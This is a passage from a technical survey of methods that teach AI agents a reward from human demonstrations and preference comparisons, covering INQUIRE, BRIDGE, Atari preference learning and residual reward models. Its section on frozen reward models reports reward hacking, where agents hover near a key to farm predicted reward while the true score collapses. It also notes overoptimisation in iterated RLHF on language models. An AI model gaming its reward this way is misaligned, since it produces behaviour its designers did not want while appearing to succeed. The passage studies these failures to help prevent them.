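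The researchers compared INQUIRE with DemPref, which received three demonstrations and then chose comparisons by volume removal, and with robots that could make only one kind of request. They measured the angle between the learned and true weights, and the reward of the resulting behaviour in ten test situations. Averaged across the tasks, INQUIRE did best on both measures over the course of learning and had the best trade-off between accuracy and total cost.

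INQUIRE's advantage was clearest when every request started from the same state. A perfect teacher gives almost the same demonstration each time from that state, so a second one adds almost nothing. INQUIRE can predict this and switch to another type of query, while DemPref still collects all three demonstrations.

Fitzgerald and colleagues conclude that adapting the type of request works better than following a fixed order. The comparison with DemPref doesn't isolate that effect, because DemPref also used more demonstrations and a worse rule for choosing comparisons. A fairer control would be a robot that always takes one demonstration and then chooses comparisons by information gain, as Bıyık and colleagues propose. INQUIRE followed almost exactly this order in three of the four tasks, so it might have had little advantage over such a robot.

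The simulated teacher also made no mistakes. Fitzgerald and colleagues point out that a flawed demonstration may still be good enough to complete the task, but a mistaken answer to a comparison gives the robot the opposite of the person's preference. They suggest a separate β for each kind of reply.

### Why comparisons take over

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, had already found the same order in a simpler simulation. They proposed choosing the type of feedback by information gain, but their experiment used a related rule that assumes people never make mistakes. The robot keeps the set of reward functions that fit every reply so far, and requests the type of feedback that should leave the smallest set.

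The experiment used eight grids of 25 by 25 cells, four for learning and four for testing. The reward depended on three features, the red, green and blue values of the cells on a route. Each grid had ten pairs of start and goal points. In each round, the robot could ask for a demonstration between one of these pairs or for a comparison of two routes. The researchers ran ten rounds for each of 50 true rewards.

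Demonstrations were the better choice early on and comparisons later. Using both left a smaller set of possible rewards and lost less reward on the test grids than demonstrations alone, and it took fewer rounds than comparisons alone. If anything, the rule favoured demonstrations, since it scored them by the average size of the remaining set but scored comparisons by the worst case.

INQUIRE switches to comparisons because a demonstration reveals only which route is best. Once the same routes are best under all the remaining rewards, the robot can predict every demonstration and learns nothing from another. A comparison can still distinguish between those rewards because it can include routes that nobody would demonstrate.

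Suppose a person dislikes each metre of mud as much as m extra minutes of travel, where m is between 0 and 1. They can take 5 minutes and cross 10 metres of mud, or take 10 minutes and stay dry. If they demonstrate the dry route, m must be at least 0.5, and repeating the demonstration adds no information. The robot can then ask them to compare two worse routes, one taking 12 minutes with 4 metres of mud and the other taking 15 minutes with none. They prefer the second only if m is above 0.75, so their answer halves the remaining range. The dry route is still best on the original journey whichever they prefer, but their answer could change the best route on a new one.

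The hard constraints make this experiment a poor guide to learning from unreliable teachers. A single mistaken demonstration can permanently exclude the true reward, whereas under a Bayesian belief it would only make that reward less likely. Jeon and colleagues also gave both kinds of feedback the same cost, though they note that costs would be easy to add.

### Letting the robot choose with real people

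Callaghan (2023), in *Exploring Diverse Interaction Types for Human-in-the-Loop Robot Learning*, found less support for switching. He simulated pizza topping placement with six features, pairing three learners with three teachers that differed in how they represented the reward. In six of the nine pairings, learners that used only demonstrations scored higher after 20 requests than learners that chose among all four kinds of help. The two tied in two pairings, and choosing did better in one. When the learner and teacher both used simple weighted features, the final scores were 0.999 with demonstrations alone, 0.999 with free choice and 0.665 with comparisons alone.

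These results favour demonstrations partly because of how the test worked. The teacher demonstrated perfectly, and the score measured how closely the learner's pizza matched the teacher's ideal one, which is what a demonstration shows. Each result averaged only ten sessions, and some varied widely. Still, the results show that a learner can maximise expected information gain at every step and behave worse than one that keeps asking for demonstrations.

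Callaghan then had 11 people teach the pizza and Lunar Lander tasks. In each session, the learner made ten requests and chose the type of each. One learner used simple weighted features, and another also learned the preferred value of each feature. In the pizza task, the first mostly requested demonstrations, while the second began with demonstrations and then favoured comparisons. Both learned the task. In Lunar Lander, the first learner started with corrections and then switched to comparisons. It improved quickly but then got worse, and Callaghan suggests that people's answers to the comparisons may have been hard to learn from.

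The study also showed how much the choice depends on the alternatives the robot considers. Generating new Lunar Lander runs took minutes, so Callaghan used 2,200 stored runs. In the original simulations, the learner had almost always requested demonstrations. With the stored runs, its requests were more varied, both with people and when he repeated the simulations. But no group taught a learner that followed a fixed order or made only one kind of request, so the study can't show whether letting the learner choose was worthwhile.

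Anand, Nwagwu and colleagues (2025) propose a more recent method that chooses the format of feedback by its expected information, the effort it requires and the probability that the person will provide it. They use the method to teach robots to avoid undesirable behaviour. They report that it learned efficiently in simulation and that a user study with a physical robot supported its practicality. Including the probability of a reply is useful because the person may not give a demonstration when the robot requests one.

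### How many comparisons a demonstration is worth

INQUIRE chooses whether to request a demonstration or a comparison next. *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi, 2025) instead studies how a whole set of demonstrations affects later learning from comparisons. Its algorithm, BRIDGE, uses demonstrations to narrow the set of possible policies, where a policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. BRIDGE then learns the reward weights from comparisons and uses them to pick the best remaining policy.

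BRIDGE first trains a policy to imitate the demonstrations (behavioural cloning). It then keeps every policy whose distribution of trajectories is close enough to the imitation policy's in Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The permitted distance shrinks roughly as 1/√n with n demonstrations. In each later round, BRIDGE runs two of the remaining policies and collects a preference between the two trajectories.

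Regret is the reward lost by running these policies instead of the expert's, added up over T rounds. Macuglia and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

regret ≤ Õ( √T × √log(1 + T/n) + √T / √(n × γ) )

The symbol Õ hides constants and logarithmic factors, and γ is the smallest nonzero probability with which the expert reaches any state-action pair at a given step. The bound grows with the number of rounds, shrinks with the number of demonstrations, and is larger when the expert reaches some of these pairs only rarely.

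The second term suggests a rough exchange rate between demonstrations and comparisons, though not a fixed one. Dividing this term by T gives 1/√(T × n × γ), which limits part of the average loss per round. Because n and T appear only as a product, doubling the demonstrations has the same effect as doubling the comparisons. With 10 demonstrations and 100 comparisons, one more demonstration lowers this limit as much as ten more comparisons. Extra demonstrations reduce the first term only slowly when T is much larger than n. These are changes in a guarantee, so they can't predict how many questions a particular person would save.

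*Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) proves that the number of trial runs needed to find a nearly optimal policy can fall in proportion to the number of expert demonstrations, and it extends the theory to learning from human feedback. Macuglia and colleagues later described their own closely related analysis as the first of its kind.

The BRIDGE bound relies on several assumptions:

- The expert's policy is the best one, and the set of policies under consideration includes it.
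- The learner's models can represent how the environment really works.
- The features are known, and both they and the reward weights have limited size.
- Answers follow the Bradley–Terry model.
- γ is greater than zero.

The first assumption rules out the misleading demonstrations that comparisons are supposed to correct. The theorem's limit on the permitted distance is also very loose. For 1,000 demonstrations in a small 4 by 4 grid, at 95% confidence, the limit is above 30, but the Hellinger distance can't exceed 1, so no policies would be excluded. The experiments did exclude many policies, so they must have used a much smaller limit, without the theorem's guarantee that the best policy remains.

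The experiments covered a five-state problem with 2 demonstrations, the small grid with 10, a two-jointed arm with 20 and a four-legged robot with 30. Trained or computed experts gave the demonstrations, and the true reward determined the answers. BRIDGE had less total regret on all four tasks than either behavioural cloning or learning from comparisons alone. On the two robot tasks, each round used ten answers about the same pair of policies, so a run of 200 rounds used 2,000 answers, far more than most people would give.

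Macuglia and colleagues also measured how much of the original set of policies remained in the grid after different numbers of demonstrations. They made some demonstrations noisy by replacing a share of the expert's actions with random ones.

| Demonstrations | No random actions | 10% random actions | 20% random actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| 40 | 58.5% | 80.4% | 95.3% |
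| 80 | 28.9% | 66.3% | 92.0% |
| 1,000 | 8.0% | 65.6% | 95.4% |

With clean demonstrations, the set kept shrinking as more were added. With 10% random actions, increasing the number from 80 to 1,000 made almost no difference, and with 20%, the demonstrations excluded very little no matter how many there were. So the number of comparisons a demonstration can replace depends heavily on its quality.

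Random errors leave most policies in the set, so comparisons can still distinguish between them. Consistent errors could do more harm, because the demonstrations would agree with one another and the set could shrink around the wrong policy. In a test with the two-jointed arm, setting the permitted distance too small excluded the best policies. BRIDGE never tries a policy outside the set, so no number of answers could remove the resulting regret.

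## Atari games: demonstrations and preferences with a neural reward model

The combined methods described so far rely on features that a designer has chosen. Useful features are hard to list for a video game, where the agent's only input is pixels. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) instead trained a neural network to compute the reward from the screen. The network learned mainly from comparisons of short clips, while the agent playing the game first learned from demonstrations.

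The Atari work was an early large test of combining demonstrations with preferences. The Alignment Newsletter remarked that most earlier work had used only one kind of feedback. Developers now usually train language models in a similar order. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) describes a first stage in which the model imitates demonstrations, followed by reinforcement learning with a reward derived from preference judgements.

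### The training loop

The player is an agent, a program that sees the last four frames of the game and picks one of 18 actions. The researchers blacked out the score so that the agent couldn't read it. Training then went as follows:

1. An expert game tester plays several episodes.
2. The agent learns to imitate the expert, then plays the game itself.
3. An annotator compares pairs of clips from this play, each about 1.7 seconds long. The annotator can prefer one clip, call them equal or say that they can't be compared, in which case the program discards the pair.
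4. The reward model learns from these answers, and the agent trains on the demonstrations again, this time with predicted rewards.
5. The agent plays another 100,000 steps while learning to maximise the predicted reward. The annotator compares clips from the new play, and the reward model trains on all the answers so far.

Step 5 repeats 500 times, for 50 million training steps in total. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) had introduced the same loop without demonstrations.

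The reward model predicts a reward for each step, and a clip's reward is the sum over its 25 steps. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between two clips into a predicted answer. To allow for slips, the researchers assumed that 10% of answers are random:

P(A preferred to B) = 0.9 × Bradley–Terry probability + 0.05

If clip A's predicted reward is 1 higher than clip B's, the Bradley–Terry probability is 0.73 and the adjusted probability is 0.71. The adjusted probability never goes above 0.95, which limits how much a single wrong answer can distort the model. Training changes the network's weights to maximize the probability of the recorded answers.

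This produces a single reward function, not a probability distribution over possible ones, so information gain can't be calculated. The program picks clips at random. Ibarz and colleagues would have preferred to pick clips the model was unsure about, but estimating that uncertainty with several networks slowed training and didn't improve on random choice. Demonstrations therefore affect the questions only by changing how the agent plays, and thus which clips are available to compare.

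### Which demonstrations inform the reward

Most of the work that demonstrations do here has no direct effect on the reward model. The agent learns by a method from Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*. It estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect after action a in state s, and usually takes the action with the highest value. In states from the demonstrations, training also applies a penalty:

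penalty = max over a of [Q(s, a) + margin(a)] − Q(s, expert's action)

The margin is 0 for the expert's action and, in the Atari preference experiments, 1 for every other action. If the expert's action has a value of 2.0 and the best alternative has a value of 1.6, the penalty is (1.6 + 1) − 2.0 = 0.6. Training reduces the penalty until the expert's action is valued at least 1 higher than the alternative. This makes the agent imitate the expert before it has any useful reward, and the penalty applies throughout training, whatever the reward model predicts.

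The agent also keeps the demonstrations permanently in its memory of past play. The reward model assigns rewards to the demonstrated steps, so the agent can learn that a distant room is valuable before reaching it. This helps the agent explore but does not train the reward model.

In some experiments, the reward model also learned from automatic labels. The program paired each clip from the agent's initial play with a random clip from the demonstrations and recorded the demonstration as preferred. The 500 initial comparisons contain 1,000 clips, so this added 1,000 labels without extra human work. These made up two thirds of the labels at the start of training and 13% by the end.

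Many of these labels must be wrong individually, since in 1.7 seconds the expert may be crossing an empty room while the agent happens to score. Over many pairs, though, the reward model should learn to favour screens that the expert reaches and the untrained agent doesn't, which rewards the agent for heading towards them. The program makes these labels only from the agent's initial play, so they don't prevent the agent from surpassing the expert later. By contrast, LEOPARD, a more recent method, ranks demonstrations above all of the agent's behaviour. Mixing automatic labels with ordinary ones also avoids the instability that can come from training a reward model on demonstrations alone and then fine-tuning it.

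Language-model researchers have extended the same idea. Wiliński and colleagues train a small classifier to tell expert responses from the model's own and use it as a reward. They report improvements even for models that had already learned to imitate the demonstrations. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, also learn a reward without preference data, and report that their method compares favourably with the best methods that use only demonstrations.

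### Scores on nine games

Ibarz and colleagues used six games from earlier studies and added three that are hard to explore: Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The full budget was 6,800 labels, with 500 provided at the start and the rest at a falling rate. The rate fell to half its initial value after 5 million steps and to a tenth after 45 million. Other runs used 3,400, 1,700 or 1,133 labels. In most experiments a program provided the labels using the true game score, and the researchers ran each of these conditions three times.

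The table gives average scores with the full budget. The imitation scores come from Hester and colleagues, who used the same demonstrations but a slightly different imitation method.

| Game | Expert | Imitation only | Preferences only | Demonstrations, preferences and automatic labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 366 | 3,000 | 4,100 |
| Breakout | 38 | 3.5 | 100 | 85 |
| Enduro | 641 | 135 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
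| Hero | 71,023 | 5,903 | Not given | 35,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 576 | No progress | 3,000 |
| Pong | −8 | −20 | 19 | 19 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 43,048 | No progress | 52,000 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 5,134 | 5,800 | 14,000 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 196 | 1,000 | 500 |

The paper's main claim is that combining demonstrations with preferences beat imitation in seven of the nine games with about 1,000 comparisons. With more labels, the combined method beat imitation in every game except Private Eye, even without automatic labels. But imitation is a weak baseline, and the combined method still scored less than a tenth as much as the expert in Montezuma's Revenge and less than a hundredth as much in Seaquest.

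The other main claim is that the agent reached superhuman play in Pong and Enduro. The expert was poor at both games, losing at Pong by eight points on average. Training on preferences alone did as well as the combined method in Pong and better in Enduro, so the superhuman scores are evidence for learning from comparisons, not for adding demonstrations.

### What demonstrations added, game by game

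Demonstrations made a large difference in four games: Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Q*bert. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents trained on preferences alone made no progress. An agent that acts at random almost never scores in these games, so nearly every comparison is between two clips with no points, and the answers give very little information about what to do.

Hester and colleagues' results confirm that exploration was the obstacle. Their agents received the true game score as the reward, but without demonstrations they still averaged only 0.1 points in Montezuma's Revenge and 154 in Private Eye, compared with 4,638 and 42,457 with demonstrations. Even a perfect reward model would therefore not have enabled the agents that learned from preferences alone to succeed.

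In Q*bert, however, demonstrations barely mattered when the reward was the true score (21,793 points with them, 20,694 without). When the reward was learned from preferences, they more than doubled the score, and demonstrations with 1,133 labels beat 6,800 labels alone. Exploration therefore can't be the whole explanation, although the comparison is rough because the true-score results, from Hester and colleagues, are for the best stretch of a longer run. Demonstrations may also have given the annotator more varied clips to compare, or kept the agent playing sensibly where the learned reward was wrong.

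Demonstrations made no significant difference in Beamrider, Breakout and Pong. They hurt performance in Enduro, because the imitation penalty kept pushing a good agent to play like a mediocre expert. When the researchers gradually removed the penalty during training, scores rose in Enduro but fell in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, so neither approach suited every game.

Private Eye was also the only game in which preferences seriously hurt performance. Agents that used demonstrations and preferences without automatic labels did worse than pure imitation. Automatic labels reversed this, and they also helped in Hero and Montezuma's Revenge. They made no significant difference in most of the other games and lowered scores in Breakout, where the best strategy is to send the ball through a tunnel behind the wall. The expert never did this, so the labels trained the reward model to assign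 higher reward to inferior play.

A fifth of the demonstration data, typically a single episode, improved scores significantly, and half worked about as well as the full set. The five episodes of Montezuma's Revenge took about 20 minutes to play, while 6,800 preference labels take about nine hours at the researchers' estimate of 750 an hour. The researchers conclude that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

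The method was also fragile. When a small error placed the black box over the score differently in the demonstrations than in the agent's own frames, the agent's scores fell to zero in the games that depended most on demonstrations.

### Mistakes by human labellers

The researchers repeated the experiment with contractors providing all the labels, using either 6,800 or 3,400. The contractors' labels led to better results than the program's only in Beamrider. Results were about the same in most games, but clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong.

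The annotators mislabeled between 5% and 10% of pairs. Simulated errors at this rate had little effect on most games but significantly reduced performance in Montezuma's Revenge. Games with sparse scoring are vulnerable to such errors because few pairs differ in score. For example, if only 2% of pairs differ in score and the annotator mislabels 5% at random, 6,800 labels would include 136 that concern a real difference and 340 that are wrong.

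In other cases, people deliberately gave labels that differed from the game's score. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips in which the character died, although the game doesn't deduct points for this, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they rewarded hitting the ball more than scoring, so the agent sometimes let the ball drop to get an easy hit on the restart. People also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, but this trapped it in repetitive behaviour. Demonstrations guided exploration more reliably because they show a whole route.

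Such shaping can sometimes help. Christiano and colleagues found that human labels worked better than synthetic ones in Enduro, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking other cars.

Even perfectly accurate comparisons don't show how large a difference is. A program that compares scores gives the same answer for 10 points against 11 as for 10 against 100. Skalse and colleagues prove this loss of scale for error-free comparisons. It may have mattered in Seaquest, where the agent never learned to surface for air. The reward model failed to capture how much more the game rewards bringing divers to the surface than shooting enemies, and the reward from extra shooting time outweighed the small penalty for dying.

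### What happened when the reward model was frozen

To test the learned rewards, Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward model from the best run in each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained while the model was still being updated, although a finished reward model should make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse. The predicted reward rose while the true score collapsed, which is a sign of reward hacking, where an agent finds behaviour that earns reward without doing what the designer wanted.

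Some loopholes arise because a label applies to a whole clip and doesn't identify which of its 25 steps deserved the credit. Suppose the model gives some reward to the steps just before the character picks up a key. An agent can then collect predicted reward indefinitely by approaching the key, backing away and approaching again.

Continuing to collect comparisons during training closes the loophole because the clips come from the agent's current play. Once the agent spends much of its time hovering near the key, the annotator sees clips of hovering. If the model predicts a reward of 3 for a clip of hovering and 1 for a clip of real progress, it assigns an 84% probability to the annotator choosing hovering. When the annotator chooses progress instead, training lowers the predicted reward for hovering.

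Demonstrations alone can't do this. The expert never hovers, so no demonstration shows that hovering is bad. The imitation penalty applies only in states from the demonstrations, and the automatic labels were made before the agent discovered hovering. Continuing to make automatic labels from new play would lower the reward for hovering, but it would also lower the reward for any play better than the expert's. Comparing two of the agent's own clips can distinguish an exploit from an improvement.

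Christiano and colleagues had seen a related failure without demonstrations. When they made all their preference queries at the start of training, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played endless rallies.

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, looked for the causes. They learned rewards for a simulated running robot from synthetic comparisons, then trained new agents on the frozen rewards. With the same number of comparisons, more practice between rounds of questions made the original agent run better but the new agents do worse. After long practice, most clips showed good running, and McKinney and colleagues suspect that the reward model had too few examples of how to get from bad running to good. In a small grid world, averaging five reward models removed the failures, because it reduced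 accidental high rewards in places the data didn't cover.

This suggests that starting with demonstrations has a drawback. The agent's clips are better from the outset, which could leave the reward model with fewer examples of poor play. The three games with the worst hacking are among the four that depended most on demonstrations, but they are also the hardest to explore, and nobody has separated the two explanations. The drawback matters only to someone who wants to reuse the reward, since the agent trained alongside the reward model is enough if the goal is one good agent for one game.

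Fresh comparisons do not completely solve the problem. Ibarz and colleagues saw temporary drops in the score during normal training, especially with noisy labels. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) trained a small language model with four rounds of new comparisons, using a larger model in place of the human. Exploitation of the reward model tended to shrink with each round, but some remained after the fourth. Keeping all the old comparisons helped a great deal.

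### Why thousands of labels instead of tens

DemPref's participants answered 15 preference queries, and its simulations used a few dozen at most, while the Atari experiments used at least 1,133. Most of the difference comes from the Atari reward model having no predefined features. DemPref only had to learn three or four weights for quantities that already described the task. The Atari model has more than 60,000 weights and has to learn to recognize a ball or a key from pixels before it can learn how either affects the reward.

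Annotators also compared clips of a second or two instead of whole trajectories. Christiano and colleagues note that this is why they needed less than ten times as much human time as earlier work with hand-made features, despite collecting about a hundred times as many comparisons. In games with rare rewards, many of these comparisons are ties. Selecting clip pairs at random wastes further questions, and the reward model needs new labels throughout training because the agent keeps reaching new situations.

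Choosing pairs more carefully and using recorded data can considerably reduce the number of answers needed. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) starts with a fixed collection of recorded behaviour and chooses pairs for which several candidate rewards give different estimates of long-term value. This avoids questions about details that no good policy would encounter. With ten synthetic answers per task, the method averaged a score of 65 on ten simulated robot-arm tasks, compared with 30 for an earlier method that chooses pairs by differences in the reward itself. In five Atari games, 15 people gave 50 answers each per game, and the method beat four alternatives in all five.

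Some of the learner's performance comes from the recordings themselves. In the robot-arm tasks, 5% of them came from a noisy version of a scripted expert, so the learner didn't have to discover good behaviour. On one pushing task, the same learner scored 57.5 with a reward of zero everywhere and 59.1 with the reward learned from ten answers. On a sweeping task the answers mattered far more, raising the score from 29 to 78.5.

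## Residual reward models: keeping the demonstration reward and learning a correction

In the Atari work, demonstrations mainly trained the agent, while comparisons trained the reward model. A more direct approach is to learn a neural reward from demonstrations with IRL, then continue training the same network on comparisons. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, found that this can fail. On a simulated button-pressing task, a robot arm trained with the fine-tuned reward plateaued at 20% success. When the researchers instead froze the demonstration reward and trained a second network to correct it, the arm reached 100%.

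A residual reward model is the sum of the frozen reward and the correction. The frozen reward can come from any source, so Cao and colleagues could compare rewards learned from demonstrations with rewards written by a person or a language model. Rewards learned from demonstrations usually helped, but a simple hand-written reward helped more in most tasks.

### Why fine-tuning failed

The demonstration reward came from adversarial IRL, which trains a reward to distinguish the expert's steps from the agent's while training the agent to earn more of that reward. Preference comparisons train the reward network on a different objective, which depends only on the difference in total reward between two clips.

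Cao and colleagues blame the change of objective. During training, the gradient determines the direction and size of the change to each of the network's weights. The two objectives change the weights in different directions, and the gradient falls almost to zero when training switches from one to the other, so the answers to the preference queries barely change the reward.

The function at the end of the network could be one cause of this. Reward networks of this kind often end in tanh, which keeps the output between −1 and 1 and is almost flat near those limits. If the first stage of training pushes an output to 0.99, tanh shrinks the gradient to 2% of its size, even for a pair that the network ranks wrongly.

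The fine-tuned network did worse than PEBBLE, a widely used method that learns a neural reward from comparisons, without demonstrations. PEBBLE finished at 93.6% on the same task with 5,000 answers.

A change of objective can't be the whole problem, however, because fine-tuning can damage a reward even when both stages learn from comparisons. Marta, Holk and colleagues (2025) found this in *FLoRA*, where they used 200 synthetic answers to teach a simulated robot that could already close a drawer to close it from the right. The fine-tuned network gave high reward only to a narrow set of situations. The robot learned to avoid the left side, but it could end up pushing the table instead of the drawer. They call this catastrophic reward forgetting.

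One network hardly learned from the answers and the other learned too much from them, but the remedies for the two failures are similar. Marta and colleagues also freeze the original reward, but they add a small correction inside each layer of the network. For a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, the correction has 8,192 adjustable numbers instead of 65,536. Another remedy is to train one network on demonstrations and comparisons at the same time, which avoids switching from one to the other.

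### The fixed reward and its correction

The residual model gives each step the reward

r(s, a) = r⁰(s, a) + r′(s, a, r⁰(s, a))

where r⁰ is the frozen reward and r′ is the correction. The correction network receives r⁰ as one of its inputs. The Bradley–Terry formula turns r into predicted answers, and training changes only r′.

This form follows from Bayes' rule if the prior is a Gaussian centred on r⁰ with spread σ:

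P(r | answers) ∝ P(answers | r) × exp(−(r − r⁰)² / 2σ²)

Taking logarithms and writing r′ for r − r⁰ gives

log P(r | answers) = Σ log P(answer | r⁰ + r′) − r′² / 2σ² + constant

The most probable reward maximises this expression, so it minimises

−Σ log P(answer | r⁰ + r′) + r′² / 2σ²

The first term is the ordinary preference loss, and the second penalises large corrections. If training averages the first term over N answers, it must also divide the penalty by N. The paper's derivation leaves out this division. Without it, the prior's influence would stay constant however many answers are collected.

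Suppose the demonstration reward scores clip A 2 points above clip B, but the person prefers B. If we treat this gap as the only unknown and set σ = 1, one answer for B reduces the most probable gap to 1.23, and four answers reduce it to zero. With σ = 2, one answer reduces it to zero. σ therefore has the same role as the β that DemPref assigns to demonstrations.

The experiments replace the penalty with a cap. A tanh function keeps the correction for each step between −1 and 1, with no penalty for larger corrections within those limits. This corresponds to a flat prior over a band around r⁰ rather than a Gaussian. The scale of r⁰ therefore matters a great deal. If r⁰ rates hovering beside the button 3 points per step above pressing it, the correction can change the difference by at most 2, so pressing will still be rated lower no matter how many queries are answered.

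### What a single best guess loses

The fixed term preserves the information from the demonstration throughout training. It also requires little work from the designer, because people can supply one approximate reward more easily than a probability distribution over rewards, as Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) point out in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*.

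A residual reward model doesn't capture how well the demonstrations support each part of the reward. DemPref's prior can be narrow for one weight and wide for another, while a Gaussian with a single σ treats r⁰ as equally reliable in states the expert visited often and states the expert never reached. The most probable reward is also a single function, like the Atari reward model, so it can't be used to choose queries by information gain, which requires a distribution over rewards.

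Cao and colleagues train three correction networks, and disagreement between them is a rough substitute. In the version that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested, the machine queries the pairs on which the networks' predictions differ most. But all three networks share the same r⁰, so their disagreement reflects only uncertainty about the correction.

Suppose the networks correct the gap between two clips by −0.5, 0 and 0.5. If r⁰ rates the clips equally, the predicted chance that the person picks the first is 38%, 50% or 62%, so the pair looks worth asking about. If r⁰ favours the first clip by 5 points, all three predictions are about 99%, so the machine skips the pair. It will therefore tend to miss the questions that could reveal a confident mistake in the demonstration reward. Information gain has the same weakness after a misleading demonstration.

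### How much the demonstrations helped

The main tests used five simulated robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark. A trained agent, not a person, produced 50 demonstrations for each task, and a program answered the preference queries using the true reward. In the standard setting, the program compared 50 pairs of clips every 5,000 steps, or 10,000 pairs over a million steps.

The hand-written prior was simple. It penalised the distance from the gripper to the object and the distance from the object to its target. The 2025 version of the paper ran each condition with five random seeds and reported success rates averaged over the whole of training, so a method scores well by learning quickly:

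| Task | Preferences only (PEBBLE) | With demonstration prior | With hand-written prior | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button-press | 70.6% | 74.4% | 88.1% | 91.4% |
| Sweep-into | 28.2% | 40.8% | 48.8% | 79.8% |
| Window-open | 84.4% | 86.4% | 87.9% | 92.0% |
| Door-unlock | 73.7% | 79.4% | 76.3% | 90.6% |
| Door-open | 64.9% | 74.8% | 82.9% | 91.2% |

The August 2026 revision doubled the number of seeds to ten and added a prior written by a language model. The demonstration prior again beat preferences alone, but it was usually the weakest of the three priors when the robot received exact positions instead of images.

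This ranking partly reflects how easy the tasks are to describe. In several, an agent could learn from the hand-written reward without any answers to preference queries. Demonstrations would be more valuable for a task whose goal nobody can write as a pair of distances.

The tests with fewer answers bear more directly on how many questions a demonstration saves. These figures, also from the 2025 version, are success rates at the end of training:

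| Task and total answers | Preferences only | With demonstration prior | With hand-written prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep-into, 5,000 | 38.0% | 79.3% | 96.0% |
| Button-press, 5,000 | 93.6% | 71.3% | 97.0% |
| Button-press, 2,000 | 85.3% | 76.3% | 98.0% |
| Button-press, 1,000 | 59.0% | 45.6% | 97.3% |

On Button-press, the hand-written prior with 1,000 answers did better than preferences alone (PEBBLE) with 5,000. The demonstration prior did worse than PEBBLE at all three budgets. Cao and colleagues suggest that the demonstration reward is too weak to guide the agent, which therefore depends more on the learned correction. That explains why the demonstration prior did worse than the hand-written one, but not why it did worse than PEBBLE, which depends entirely on the answers.

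Part of the reason may be that the residual method skips PEBBLE's first stage, in which the agent practises reaching varied situations before anyone compares clips. The researchers attribute the residual method's slightly worse performance than PEBBLE on Door-unlock, with r⁰ set to zero, to this omission. A weak prior may not make up for the lost exploration.

The timing of the answers also mattered. When the program gave 50 answers every 20,000 steps, or 2,500 in all, the demonstration prior led 82.5% to 54.6% on Button-press. Even a flawed reward gives the agent something to pursue during a long wait for answers. With five seeds per condition, these reversals are a reason not to quote any single figure for the number of questions saved.

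### Learning from images

Demonstrations looked much better when the robot had to learn from camera images, in experiments that used at least 100 demonstrations. In the 2025 version, the success rate averaged over training was 60.2% on Button-press and 1.6% on Sweep-into with preferences alone. Adding the demonstration prior raised these averages to 89.5% and 66.4%, while the better of two hand-written priors reached 74.9% and 44.9%.

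The hand-written priors were at a disadvantage because they couldn't use the object's current position. The better one rewarded the gripper for approaching the object's starting position, which doesn't help once the object moves. The demonstration prior also came with an encoder that adversarial IRL had already trained on the task. The encoder is the part of the network that turns an image into a short list of numbers.

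When the researchers gave every method the same encoder, the hand-written priors improved and sometimes outperformed the demonstration prior, which still learned quickly. PEBBLE still performed poorly, especially on Sweep-into. So some of the benefit of demonstrations came from the visual features the network learned from them, rather than from the learned reward. Those features still help a robot that has only a camera, but a designer could combine them with a hand-written reward.

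### When answers are wrong

To test the effect of mistaken answers, Cao and colleagues reversed 10% of the answers at random. In the revised paper, the success rate was 46.5% with the demonstration prior, 98.8% with a hand-written prior, and 16.0% for MRN, a baseline without a prior. MRN also uses the agent's learning progress to train the reward.

Random reversals do so much damage because they affect obvious choices as often as close ones. Suppose the model correctly rates one clip 10 points above another. A reversed answer then adds about 10 to the loss, and training changes the correction to reduce that loss. The formula Ibarz and colleagues used for Atari never gives an answer a probability below 5%, so the same mistake adds at most 3. The residual model's loss has no such limit, and adding one would be an easy improvement to test.

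Wrong answers to preference queries can change only the capped correction, so a good prior limits the harm they do. A prior reward that almost solves the task alone should still work despite many wrong answers. The demonstration reward needs more correction, so it depends more on correct answers.

The size of the hand-written prior's advantage is uncertain. The 2025 version used PEBBLE as the baseline and averaged success over training. With reversed answers, average success was 34.7% for the demonstration prior, 33.4% for the hand-written prior and 18.4% for PEBBLE. In both versions, the demonstration prior's success rate was nearly double the baseline's or higher.

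Demonstrations don't protect against every kind of unreliable answer. In a test with more natural mistakes, the program erred according to the Bradley–Terry model, mostly on pairs that were nearly equal. PEBBLE then averaged 75.1%, compared with 69.4% for the demonstration prior.

### How a narrow prior limits exploration

The expert moves straight to the button, so its demonstrations show little about how to recover from a bad position. An untrained agent spends most of its time in such positions, where the reward that IRL learns is largely guesswork.

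The problem then reinforces itself, because the agent goes where r⁰ is high, the comparisons show clips of what the agent does, and the correction improves only for the behavior in those clips. If r⁰ leads the agent away from a better strategy, nobody is asked to compare that strategy with the current one.

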